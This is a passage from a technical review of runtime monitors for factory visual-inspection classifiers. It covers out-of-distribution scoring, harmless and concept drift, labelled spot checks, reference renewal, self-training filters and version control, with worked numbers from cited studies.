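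The classifier was a MobileNet, a small network suited to computers on the factory floor. Its early layers came ready-trained on everyday photographs, and only the last layers learned from the steel images. The monitor read the 1,024 features just before the output and scored them with an isolation forest. This method takes a random subset of the training vectors, picks a feature at random, and splits the subset at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting until each vector is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. An unusual vector needs few splits. With $\bar h(x)$ as the average number of splits over 100 such trees, the score is

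$$S(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(m)},$$

where $c(m)$ is the typical number of splits for a subset of $m$ vectors. For 100 vectors, $c$ is about 8.4, so a vector that needs 8.4 splits scores 0.5 and one that needs only five scores 0.66.

Banf and Steinhagen fitted the forest to "good" training images only and ran it only on parts that the classifier had passed, so it raised no alarms on parts that the line would reject anyway. They set the threshold 3.5 median absolute deviations (the median distance from the median) above the median training score. If the scores were bell-shaped, about 0.9% of familiar images would exceed that threshold.

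The main results come from Xsteel, a set of 1,360 images showing seven defect types. Each row of the table gives the results for a separate classifier, tested on the five types left out of its training. The last column is the share passed multiplied by the share the monitor missed.

| Type trained as "good" | Type trained as "defective" | Unseen defects passed as good | Share of those flagged | Unseen defects that escaped both |
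|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing roll printing | Iron sheet ash | 48% | 89% | 5% |
| Finishing roll printing | Inclusion | 31% | 76% | 7% |
| Red iron sheet | Scratches | 65% | 49% | 33% |
| Oxide scale of temperature system | Oxide scale of plate system | 41% | 99% | 0.4% |
| Iron sheet ash | Oxide scale of plate system | 58% | 97% | 2% |

All five classifiers had scored at least 98% on the defect types they were trained on, yet they passed 31% to 65% of the unseen defects. The monitor caught 82% of those misses on average. On a second dataset with six defect types, the classifiers passed 36% to 82% of the unseen defects, and the monitor caught 95% of the misses.

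The third classifier had to separate red iron sheet from scratches, so it needed only features that distinguish those two. An unseen defect that lacked the marks of a scratch could end up close to red iron sheet in feature space. The classifier would then pass it, and a monitor using the same features would not flag it. This is the most likely explanation for the 49%, though one result cannot prove it. The average of 82% is a poor guide for a plant whose classifier resembles the third one, and the plant could not tell in advance, because all five looked equally good on familiar types.

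A monitor can work well even when the classifier misses many defects. On the second dataset, the classifier that passed 82% of unseen defects had a monitor that caught all of them. In the 49% case, the scores of the wrongly passed images, as a group, still differed clearly from the training scores. A lower threshold might have caught more of these images, as might a batch test if the new defect were common enough to make up a good part of the batch.

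The published tables give no false-alarm rate, which makes the detection rates hard to judge. The rate is probably above 0.9%, because the threshold was set on the same images used to train the forest. In all five experiments on the second dataset, new images of the "good" type scored differently from the training images in Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. Real sound steel may look plainer than the defects used in its place, which could make new defects easier to detect.

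A larger feature layer helped the monitor detect unseen defects. When Banf and Steinhagen shrank the layer to as few as eight features, the classifiers worked about as well as before, but detection was typically poor. An engineer who trims a network to save computing time could therefore weaken the monitor without changing the test accuracy.

### When new objects look more typical than old ones

The red iron sheet result fits a broader criticism of distances between feature vectors. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), such methods test whether an image produces unusual features, not whether it comes from an unfamiliar source. The features may not separate familiar from unfamiliar images at all. Even if some do, the best way to measure distance depends on what the unfamiliar images look like, and the engineer does not have those images yet.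 For example, if one feature in a thousand records the number of weld beads, a training set of single beads gives the engineer no reason to give that feature extra weight.

In medical imaging, a classifier can be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) describes a classifier for surgical instruments whose average confidence was 79% on familiar images that it labelled "Grasper" and 94% on images from another dataset that it gave the same label. The unfamiliar instruments clustered near the grasper class, apparently because the network assigned anything that fitted no other class to it. Detection methods based on the classifier had an average AUROC of 34 on that dataset, well below the chance level of 50. In a factory, "good" could become the default class in the same way, and a new defect would then look more typical of that class than a part that really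 is good.

Some poor results simply come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark that included a class from the training data among the supposedly unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 33 to 91. The correction does not answer the objection about features, which its proponents tested on clean benchmarks. But the result suggests that plants should check that the images they collect to test a monitor don't show anything the classifier was trained on.

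### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

If a monitor is meant to prevent wrong verdicts, an engineer can score it on how well it does so. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) scored each alarm twice, once for whether the image was unfamiliar and once for whether cancelling the verdict prevented an error. An alarm on an unfamiliar image that the classifier had labelled correctly counted as a success on the first score and a failure on the second. For images of entirely new classes, however, they always counted cancelling the verdict as right.

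Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 datasets made from traffic signs and everyday photographs. The datasets covered new classes, noise, severe corruption, changes such as snow and fog, and deliberate attacks. One monitor redrew the input image, one drew boxes around the classifier's internal features, and one adjusted the classifier's output confidence. They rated the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every decision is right and 0 if the decisions are no better than chance.

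For new classes, the monitors scored between 0.01 and 0.23. They also made results worse on familiar images. The traffic-sign classifier's score fell from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor could cancel its verdicts. The overall conclusion was that the monitors were no more accurate than a random monitor.

That conclusion is too broad for the method as a whole. The coefficient depends on the threshold, and the confidence monitor flagged at least 99% of familiar traffic signs in two of the tests, so its threshold was clearly wrong. The classifier was also a small network with a 1990s design. Results also varied widely. The redrawing monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. The benchmark better supports the conclusion that a monitor with a badly chosen threshold can do more harm than good.

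Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, turned the second way of scoring into a general argument. They define a model's scope as the set of images that it labels correctly:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's verdict and $\Omega(x)$ the true label. An image outside this set is *out of model scope*. An ideal monitor would reject those images and accept all others, whether or not they resemble the training data. The definition depends on the classifier, so retraining changes which images the monitor ought to reject.

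They also argue that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images became unfamiliar at some point, but where to draw the line is a choice. There is much less ambiguity about whether a verdict is right.

They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using the known origin of each image, and tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or attacked, and it also rejected many correct verdicts.

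The share of missed errors depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose ten of the 10,000 images on the example line are unfamiliar, and five of those show defective parts that the classifier passes. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch these five errors but miss the ten or so false rejects on familiar images. It would therefore catch only about a third of all errors, but about 90% of the escapes. For a plant concerned mainly with escapes, the detector is more useful than the total error count suggests.

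New classes were the only case in which the perfect detector never rejected a correct verdict, because a classifier cannot be right about a class it has no label for. If the classifier has only two labels, the detector can reject correct verdicts even here, since a new kind of defect still belongs under "defective". The Xsteel classifiers correctly labelled between 35% and 69% of the unseen defects as defective, though by luck.

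Guérin and colleagues also argue that the reference should leave out training images that the network misclassifies, since these should not count as safe. Their network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving them out raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small, but the change takes only one extra run through the training set. On a factory's data, an engineer should check the misclassified images before leaving them out, since some may have wrong labels.

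Later work largely accepts this definition. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong verdicts and accepts right ones. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) trains a monitor on the original image, the classifier's features and a synthetic image generated from those features. The monitor's developers created examples of failure by blurring, rotating, brightening or adding noise to familiar images until the classifier got them wrong. A factory could produce test images the same way, though they would cover only the faults somebody thought to simulate.

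### The case for watching only the images

Three of the people who argued for judging monitors by classifier errors later co-wrote a partial defence of input monitoring. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares two monitors on a model that finds runways in aerial images. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and raised an alarm if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The model monitor checked whether the network's internal values fell inside boxes drawn around those of correct detections.

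In the table, every figure is a share of all images, so "errors caught" can be at most equal to the model's error rate.

| Test images | Model's error rate | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct results rejected | Model monitor: errors caught | Model monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 20% | 4% | 15% | 4% | 7% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 32% | 68% | 4% | 11% |
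| Strong brightening | 61% | 61% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 28% | 67% | 8% | 9% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 6% | 13% | 6% | 11% |

On undisturbed images, the model monitor caught as many errors as the input monitor and rejected fewer than half as many correct results. On noisy, bright and foggy images, the model monitor missed most of the errors, while the input monitor caught nearly all of them by rejecting almost every image. The model monitor depends on the network's internal values, which the disturbance also distorts. Using both monitors makes sense if the plant can handle the extra alarms.

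An input monitor can also miss a disturbance that causes errors. Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the error rate, but the monitor rejected about 19% of the images, the same share as without any disturbance. None of the monitor's four measures responded enough to this kind of blur.

Keeping the monitor separate from the classifier has practical advantages. A reference made of brightness values or vectors from an unmodified encoder stays usable when somebody retrains the classifier. Alarms are also easier to trace, because a fall in measured brightness can only come from the scene, the light or the camera, while an odd value in the classifier's features may also come from the way the network processed the image.

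Such a monitor can also warn of a problem before accuracy falls. A lamp that has lost 5% of its light may not cause any wrong verdicts, but it will probably go on fading. An alarm at this point would count as false if the monitor were scored by the errors it caught. It would still be useful to a maintenance technician, because changing a lamp at the end of a shift is cheaper than rechecking a day's production. An early warning is useful only if the change tends to get worse and somebody can repair it.

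### Harmless drift

Many changes in the images never get worse. A supplier may deliver fins with a slightly different sheen, or a new conveyor belt may show at the edge of the picture, and the classifier may keep working well despite either. In the runway experiment, heavy fog raised the error rate only from 20% to 29%, yet the input monitor rejected 95% of the pictures. The model's output was correct for about seven in ten of the rejected pictures.

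A larger distance from the reference does not reliably mean more errors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* cites earlier studies that found only a weak correlation between drift measures and loss of performance in production systems. In its example from business data, losing a whole group of columns has little effect, while a short delay in updating another column does serious damage.

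The proposed remedy is to reproduce the observed change on old data with known labels and measure how well the model performs. This works only if the engineer knows what kind of change occurred. The paper's example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a database fault has replaced some activity counts with zeros, even though the subscribers' behavior has not changed.

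Two existing estimation methods each assume one of these causes. Importance weighting assumes a real change in behaviour and gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes a recording fault, so it pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old labels. The table shows the error in each estimate of the model's F1 score.

| What had changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
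|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. These tests used tables of numbers, not images, but a factory faces the same choice. If the light has dimmed, an engineer can darken labelled test images by the measured amount and count the classifier's errors. If the metal is shinier, the engineer should instead check the classifier's performance on the shinier parts among the labelled images. Golden samples can help the engineer decide which test to run.

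If the estimated loss is negligible, the plant can record the change and leave the line running. The estimate would not cover a defect that appears only in the new metal, since no labelled image shows it.

### Changes that leave the images as they were

Some changes cause errors without affecting the images. Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, and 2% of them have light pitting that the customer has always accepted. If the customer stops accepting it, the classifier will pass up to 200 unacceptable parts a day. A single-image limit that flags 3% of familiar images would catch about six of the 200 by chance, and the drift alarm would have nothing to detect because the images haven't changed.

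This is concept drift in the narrow sense, and improving the distance score cannot help. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) demonstrated this on survey data. The classifier used 22 answers from each technology worker to predict whether that person had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. It relied strongly on whether people said their condition interfered with work. The researchers built a statistical model of the survey and used it to generate new respondents. In 20 steps, they weakened the link between interference and treatment by up to half, without changing how the 22 answers were generated.

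The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Three kinds of input monitor gave no reliable alarm:

- Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the most influential answers stayed above the 5% level throughout.
- The reconstruction error from a principal component analysis never crossed its limit.
- A measure of divergence between distributions did cross its limit at many steps, but it began doing so when the drift was negligible, and the alerts did not follow the size of the drift.

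The outcome follows from the simulation's design, which deliberately kept the inputs stable, so it does not show how often pure concept drift occurs. The third monitor is still a useful caution, because someone who looked only at the later steps might have credited it with detecting a change it could not measure.

Customers usually announce a new acceptance rule by letter, so the plant can relabel its stored images and test the classifier before the rule takes effect. Unannounced changes are more dangerous. Inspectors may gradually become stricter about scratches. A new alloy may produce welds that look the same but break more easily, so an image that used to indicate a sound joint no longer does.

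### What labelled spot checks add

The plant can find such errors only by having a person inspect some parts regardless of the classifier's and monitor's results. If an inspector checks 100 randomly chosen passed parts a day, which takes about 17 minutes at ten seconds each, the sample will contain about two pitted parts on average on the first day of the new rule. The chance of finding at least one is 87%.

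Random checks are much worse at catching rare defects. If the classifier passed all ten defective parts a day, the same sample would include one only every ten days on average. An input monitor could raise an alarm within minutes if those defects looked unfamiliar, so the two checks complement each other.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* offers a way to combine labelled results as they arrive. In its simplest form, the chart tests whether the odds of an event have doubled compared with the classifier's forecast. Let $p_t$ be the forecast probability that part $t$ is defective. After an inspector has labelled the part, the chart adds

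$$W_t = \begin{cases}\log\dfrac{2}{1+p_t} & \text{if the part is defective,}\\[2mm] \log\dfrac{1}{1+p_t} & \text{if it is good,}\end{cases}$$

to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + W_t).$$

If the forecast is a 1% chance of a defect, a defective part adds 0.68 to the total and a good one subtracts 0.01. About 69 good parts cancel out one defective part, so an occasional defect has no lasting effect, while several close together push the total up. The software finds the limit by simulating outcomes that agree with the forecasts.

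Other versions of the chart detect different errors, such as forecasts too close to 0 or 1. The researchers used the version for such forecasts to monitor a network that separated photographs of vehicles from those of animals and had been trained without aeroplanes or birds. The chart gave no alarm over 3,500 images that contained neither. Aeroplanes and birds then made up half of the stream, and the chart signalled on the 33rd image of the new mixture. Its false-alarm rate was one in 100,000 per image.

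The response will probably be slower in a factory than in the test. In the test, every image had a correct label and half of the images were suddenly new. A new weld defect might affect only one lamp in a thousand, and a plant might label only one lamp in a hundred. The researchers also had to use labelled images to adjust the network's raw confidence scores, which were so extreme that the chart otherwise rose from the start. Only two of the four versions they tried detected the new objects, so the choice of version matters too.

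When the chart signals, readjusting the forecasts would bring the total back down, but the researchers advise finding the cause first. The cause may be a model update, a change in conditions or new kinds of object.

Labels also have to arrive quickly. In the survey simulation, which covered about five weeks, a check on precision first raised an alert at the sixth step with immediate labels and at the tenth with labels a week late. With labels a month late, it raised no alert before the simulation ended. An inspector can label visible pitting on the spot, but a weld that fails under vibration may take months to come back from a customer, so the plant would need to test some parts to destruction to label hidden faults sooner.

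Inspectors should label the parts the monitor flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. If they label only the flagged parts, which already go to a person, nobody will find the wrong verdicts on familiar images. Labeling both also lets the plant compare the classifier's error rates on the two groups. If the classifier errs on 2% of flagged parts and 0.1% of the others, the alarms help find wrong verdicts on that line. If the rates are about equal over several thousand parts, the alarms may still reveal a failing lamp, but they don't help identify which verdicts to doubt.

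## Renewing the reference and running the monitor in production

When a plant has confirmed that its images have changed, it can restore the old conditions, extend the reference to cover the new ones, or retrain the classifier and rebuild the reference to match. The choice depends on whether the plant can undo the change and whether the classifier still works on the new images.

### Restore, extend or retrain

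| What the plant finds | What to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can undo the change, such as a smeared lens or a slipped mount | Repair the fault and leave the reference alone | The repair is incomplete |
| The change is permanent, and labelled images show that the classifier is as accurate as before | Extend the reference | The labelled images contain too few defects to show this |
| The change is permanent, and the classifier makes more errors or has to learn a new defect | Retrain the classifier and rebuild the reference | The new classifier does worse on the old images |

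A smeared lens needs cleaning even if the classifier still classifies accurately. Extending the reference to include the smeared images would stop the alarm, but the smear would probably get worse, and the next alarm would come later than it should.

Extending the reference takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the lamp line's supplier has permanently switched to a shinier alloy. As with deliberate faults, the classifier would have to catch 29 out of 29 defective lamps to give 95% confidence in a detection rate of at least 90%. If one lamp in a thousand is defective, finding 29 means inspecting about 29,000 lamps by hand, which takes about 80 hours at ten seconds each. Making bad welds in the new alloy on purpose would take less work, but would cover only the failures that somebody knows how to produce.

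The extended reference also needs new calibration images, which should be a random sample from the changed line. Images that the monitor has flagged already have expert labels, but adding them to the calibration set can make the monitor much less sensitive. Suppose an engineer adds 500 of them to the lamp line's 1,470 calibration images and resets the specification limit at the 97th percentile, without changing the summary. Only 59 images can then lie above the limit, so 485 of the 544 that exceeded the old limit would now pass.

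### How a slow fault becomes normal

Updating the reference automatically every night from the previous day's images would avoid this work, but it would also hide any fault that grows slowly enough.

Suppose familiar scores again have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the line makes 10,000 parts a day in batches of 50, and a film on the lens raises the scores by 0.01 a day. With fixed limits, the average score reaches the upper control limit of 5.42 after 42 days, and by then half of all batches raise an alarm. If the software recalculates the mean and both limits every night, each day's scores are only 0.01 above the previous day's. The plant then gets a drift alarm about every three days instead of every four, a difference nobody would notice. After 200 days the average score is 7, and more than half of the images would exceed the original specification limit of 6.9, but the updated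 limit still flags about 3%.

Because yarn lots, dyes and patterns change, Erkinov proposes refreshing the carpet detector's stored examples on a schedule with current defect-free material. However, his list of defects includes off-shade carpet. If a dye slowly weakened, each refresh could add slightly paler carpet until the detector accepted a shade it should reject. He recommends investigating a sudden change in the share of flagged material, but a gradual fault might never cause one. Photographing an approved sample of each colour before every refresh would be a better safeguard.

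Mascha's control chart takes its limits from the training images, not from recent production, so it avoids the problem until somebody retrains on drifted images. A plant can guard against that by keeping its first reference unchanged and charting new images against both it and the current one. In the example, the average would still reach the first control limit on day 42, however often the plant had updated the current limits. Whoever approves updates should also see the new images beside the original ones, because images from consecutive days will look identical.

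### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Automatic retraining can also make a classifier absorb faults. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek et al., 2024) describes a method meant to make this safer. The method uses the classifier's own predictions as labels for new production images, so nobody has to label them by hand. Some predictions are wrong, and training on them would reinforce the errors, so two filters first remove doubtful images.

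The first filter removes images with low confidence. Because raw confidence is often too high, the method divides the network's raw scores $z$ by a constant $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}.$$

A value of $T$ above 1 brings the confidences of the classes closer together. The researchers chose $T$ on validation images so that, for instance, verdicts with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. They then took the lowest threshold at which the classifier reached an F1 score of 95% on validation images, which was 0.79 for one product and 0.58 for the other. With two classes, the confidence of the winning class cannot fall below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.58 removes very few verdicts.

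The second filter removes images that differ too much from the training set. A variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a single point, supplies 64 features. A histogram of each colour channel adds brightness and colour information that the autoencoder may lose. An isolation forest, a one-class classifier that learns only from familiar images, then rejects images with unusual combinations of these numbers. The researchers tuned it on blurred, sharpened or brightened images. They wanted the filter to accept images with 1.5 or 1.8 times the normal brightness and reject those with 2.5 or 3 times.

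The method was tested on two production lines, one printing logos and text on popsicle sticks and the other packing glass bottles into boxes. Each classifier started with about 1,200 labelled images. The production data were 356 stick images and 455 bottle images from periods of on-site testing when the classifiers performed badly.

| Share of production images | Popsicle sticks | Glass bottles |
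|---|---|---|
| Kept, with the right label | 50.3% | 31.4% |
| Kept, with the wrong label | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| Rejected, with the right label | 26.0% | 35.9% |
| Rejected, with the wrong label | 14.9% | 27.3% |

The abstract reports that less than 9% of wrongly labelled data remained after filtering, a figure calculated as a share of all production images. Among the images kept for training, about 15% had wrong labels, compared with 24% of the stick images and 33% of the bottle images before filtering. For the bottles, the second filter removed most of the wrong labels that were filtered out, since the confidence filter alone kept 93% of the wrong labels.

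Abbassi and colleagues then continued training each classifier on the images that had passed both filters. For comparison, they did the same with all the production images.

| Classifier | Sticks, original validation images | Sticks, production images | Bottles, original validation images | Bottles, production images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.2 | 45.8 | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Retrained without filters | 91.7 | 48.8 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
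| Retrained with both filters | 88.0 | 59.7 | 93.8 | 79.1 |

The scores are F1 percentages. The reported improvement of "up to 14%" is the rise from 45.8 to 59.7 on the sticks, which is still far too low for inspection. The abstract's claim that the original validation results did not suffer is true only of the bottles. The stick classifier lost five points on its original images and fell below the 90% that its developers required before a trial in production. The bottle results are the better argument for filtering, because retraining without filters made that classifier worse on both old and new images.

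Even these gains may be overstated, because the production score covers the whole production set, including the images used for retraining (roughly 47% of the stick images and 30% of the bottle images). Abbassi and colleagues did not test on images from later days. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to tasks other than visual inspection, and they chose two quite different products to make the test broader. They also acknowledge that artificial image changes can be unrealistic, so they asked experts to help define them.

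### What the filters throw away

The method discards rejected images, and the paper describes no step in which a person labels them. This is a serious drawback because some of them probably show new defects.

On the bottle line, poorly adjusted exposure had changed the images, and a new defect had appeared in the form of an open mark on the body of the bottle. The classifier's predictions for the marked bottles were almost random. The filters removed most of those images, which kept many wrong labels out of the training set but also left the classifier unable to learn the defect. According to the paper, repeating the cycle would not help. However, the filters rejected only about 290 bottle images, which a person could label in under 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

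The stick images had changed because a damaged printer part was smudging the ink. Abbassi and colleagues recommend alerting the maintenance team and using the retrained classifier anyway, since future images will probably resemble the recent ones. It would be better to repair the printer and keep the old classifier, because the retrained one would probably do worse than the original once the prints looked normal again. Until the printer is repaired, an F1 score of 60% is a good reason to inspect the sticks by hand.

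### The lamp line in live use

Mascha's monitor runs on the real lamp line. The software computes a distance score alongside each verdict and sends the score and the image to a cloud database. Staff can search the images by score, collect them into new training sets and pass them to a labelling tool. A commercial control-chart program plots the scores and their limits. The screen at the line does not yet show the redrawn images that staff have asked for.

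The monitor is apparently the coupled autoencoder, since it shares most of its parameters with the classifier. Mascha recommends the Mahalanobis distance on a separate autoencoder's code but reports no production record for that version.

He reports favourable live results, but only briefly. The scores usually vary little, and the chart had triggered no unnecessary actions. He says performance and trust improved significantly, and within a year "a perceived and practical failure" became a highly reliable system. The company planned to introduce it on similar production lines.

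His dissertation gives no figures for any of this, including how many lamps the monitor checked, how many real alarms it raised, or how many defective lamps escaped before and after its introduction. The plant also relabelled images and retrained the classifier several times during that year, which could explain much of the improvement. His only figure for the real application, a class-averaged accuracy of up to 99.7%, comes from the full image collection, which probably includes training images. The experiments with drift and repairs were all simulations because the plant needed the line for production.

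Mascha reports that automatic camera adjustment had a 37% success rate in the lamp simulation with 20 images per setting. The rate was 21% with one image per setting and 35% with 100, so taking more than 20 is unlikely to help. Trying 50 settings with 20 new lamps each would use 1,000 lamps, almost two and a half hours of production on a line making 10,000 a day. Photographing the same 20 lamps repeatedly would avoid this, but might require a specially built machine.

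He also notes that he chose images for labelling by their distance score without comparing this with more advanced selection methods, and that he did not test the monitor on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of the whole image. He expects an autoencoder's redrawing error to be less useful when the familiar images vary more than lamp welds do.

### Labelling the flagged images

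A specification limit that flags 3% of 10,000 images a day flags about 110,000 a year, most of them ordinary. Specialists should not have to look at them all, so an inspector who already checks the diverted parts can record whether each one is good, has a known defect, or is unclear, and send only the unclear ones to a specialist.

On the lamp line, a process engineer labelled the first 5,000 images. Mascha wants new images labelled by someone who knows the quality requirements, such as a quality specialist or process engineer, whose time usually costs more than an operator's. Labelling near-identical images is boring, so he suggests choosing images spread across the autoencoder's codes, though he did not test this. His retraining experiments assumed that every new label was correct. Having two people label the same hundred images would show how realistic that assumption is.

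Erkinov would give carpet inspectors a small crop of each flagged area, stored with its position, time and loom number. The inspector would confirm or reject the fault and pick its type from a fixed list. He expects inspectors to review a shrinking share of the flagged areas as the models improve, but his graph of this is an illustration and isn't based on measurements.

### Keeping the operators' trust

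Fixing the first lamp classifier did not restore the operators' trust in it, and Mascha expects unnecessary alarms to damage trust in a similar way. This is plausible, but he observed only one plant and did not survey its operators.

A plant can reduce the risk by deciding who is told about each type of alarm. On the example line, only about 3% of single-image alarms were real, so these alarms should divert the part without alerting anyone. The operator should be alerted only to drift alarms, and each alert should include some of the images that caused it. The operator then records what was wrong, if anything. If the lens, light and material are fine after most of these alarms, the engineer should change the limit or the score rather than ask operators to take the alarms more seriously.

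### Frequent product changes

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied machines at Bosch that handled 25 product configurations over five years, or a new one about every ten weeks. The data came from machine sensors, not cameras, but an inspection line that changed as often would need a quick way to update both its classifier and its reference.

Software makers now sell such tools. MVTec (2025) states that HALCON's continual learning typically needs only five to ten new images and a standard processor, and that people without much machine vision expertise can use it. Wiley Industry News (2026) lists new lighting and a change of supplier as typical reasons to use it.

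This convenience is risky because extending the model also updates its out-of-distribution detection. If the light is failing, an operator could add ten dim images and make the alarm disappear. Ten images are also too few to test the extended model. Even if it labels ten new test images correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A plant should therefore restrict who can extend the model and test every extension on a larger set. According to MVTec's manual, the evaluation can include several datasets, so the user can test old and new images together.

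Ren, Köhle and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing*, went further and used a single good image for each new product variant. They extended PatchCore so that its library of patches can grow one image at a time. For each patch $p$ in the new image, their software computes the distance to the nearest patch in the library $M$,

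$$d(p, M) = \min_{m \in M} \|p - m\|^2,$$

and adds the patches with the largest distances. The library therefore grows mainly where the new variant differs from the old ones. They started with 117 arrangements of workpieces and tested the method on 35 new ones. It raised AUROC by 12% over a simpler way of extending the library and used over 80% less memory.

The method depends heavily on that one image being good. If it shows a scratch, the software will probably store the scratched patches among the first, because they are unlike anything in the library. The software then discards the image, so nobody can find the mistake later. One image also cannot show how much a product varies from day to day. In the test, the camera and light were fixed and pictures of the same variant were nearly identical, which was not true of the lamp line.

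An update can also worsen performance on old products. *InCLAD* (Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo, 2026) presents a benchmark for defect detectors that learn one component after another. After each addition, it tests the detector on every component learned so far, because a detector that forgets an old component may miss defects when that product returns. A plant can run the same test with a small labelled set for each product.

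### Time per image

The time available for each image varies widely between production lines. A line making 10,000 parts a day has more than eight seconds per part, enough for almost any score described here. Erkinov's carpet cameras would produce 144 million pixels a second under each of two kinds of lighting. Cutting each stream into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels would give about 2,200 tiles a second, leaving less than half a millisecond per tile. He would run only the anomaly detector and a compact defect detector on every tile, and use slower models only on suspicious areas.

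A smaller network also saves time. Ren and colleagues replaced PatchCore's usual network of about 69 million parameters with one of 3.9 million and ran it on a small industrial computer without using its graphics processor. Banf and Steinhagen found that shrinking the feature layer weakened detection of new defects, so an engineer should repeat the detection tests after such a change.

If the computer still can't keep up, it can compute the drift score for a random tenth of the images. A batch of 50 then takes 500 parts to fill, so the drift alarm comes later. For single-image alarms, the monitor must still check every image, because a skipped part can't trigger an alarm.

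### Version records

A distance score means little without the exact classifier, preprocessing and reference that produced it. Mascha's algorithm therefore retrains the classifier and the monitor on the same images and recalculates every limit in the same step, and HALCON requires a new fit after further training. A plant should store the classifier, preprocessing, reference and limits as one package with one version number, along with the software library versions and lists of the training and calibration images. If a new version causes trouble, the engineer can restore the previous package instead of pairing an old reference with a new classifier.

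The software should save the reference's version number with every verdict and score. Otherwise a control chart may show a jump on the day of an update, and an operator may look for a fault in the camera when only the reference has changed.

Each package should also contain a few raw images with their known scores. Each time the software starts, it scores these images again and should get the same results, apart from rounding. Because the test does not involve the camera, a larger difference means that something in the software has changed, perhaps the image decoder.

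The record should include the reason for each update and who approved it. An engineer who finds six extensions in a row, each for slightly darker images, will know that the light needs replacing.
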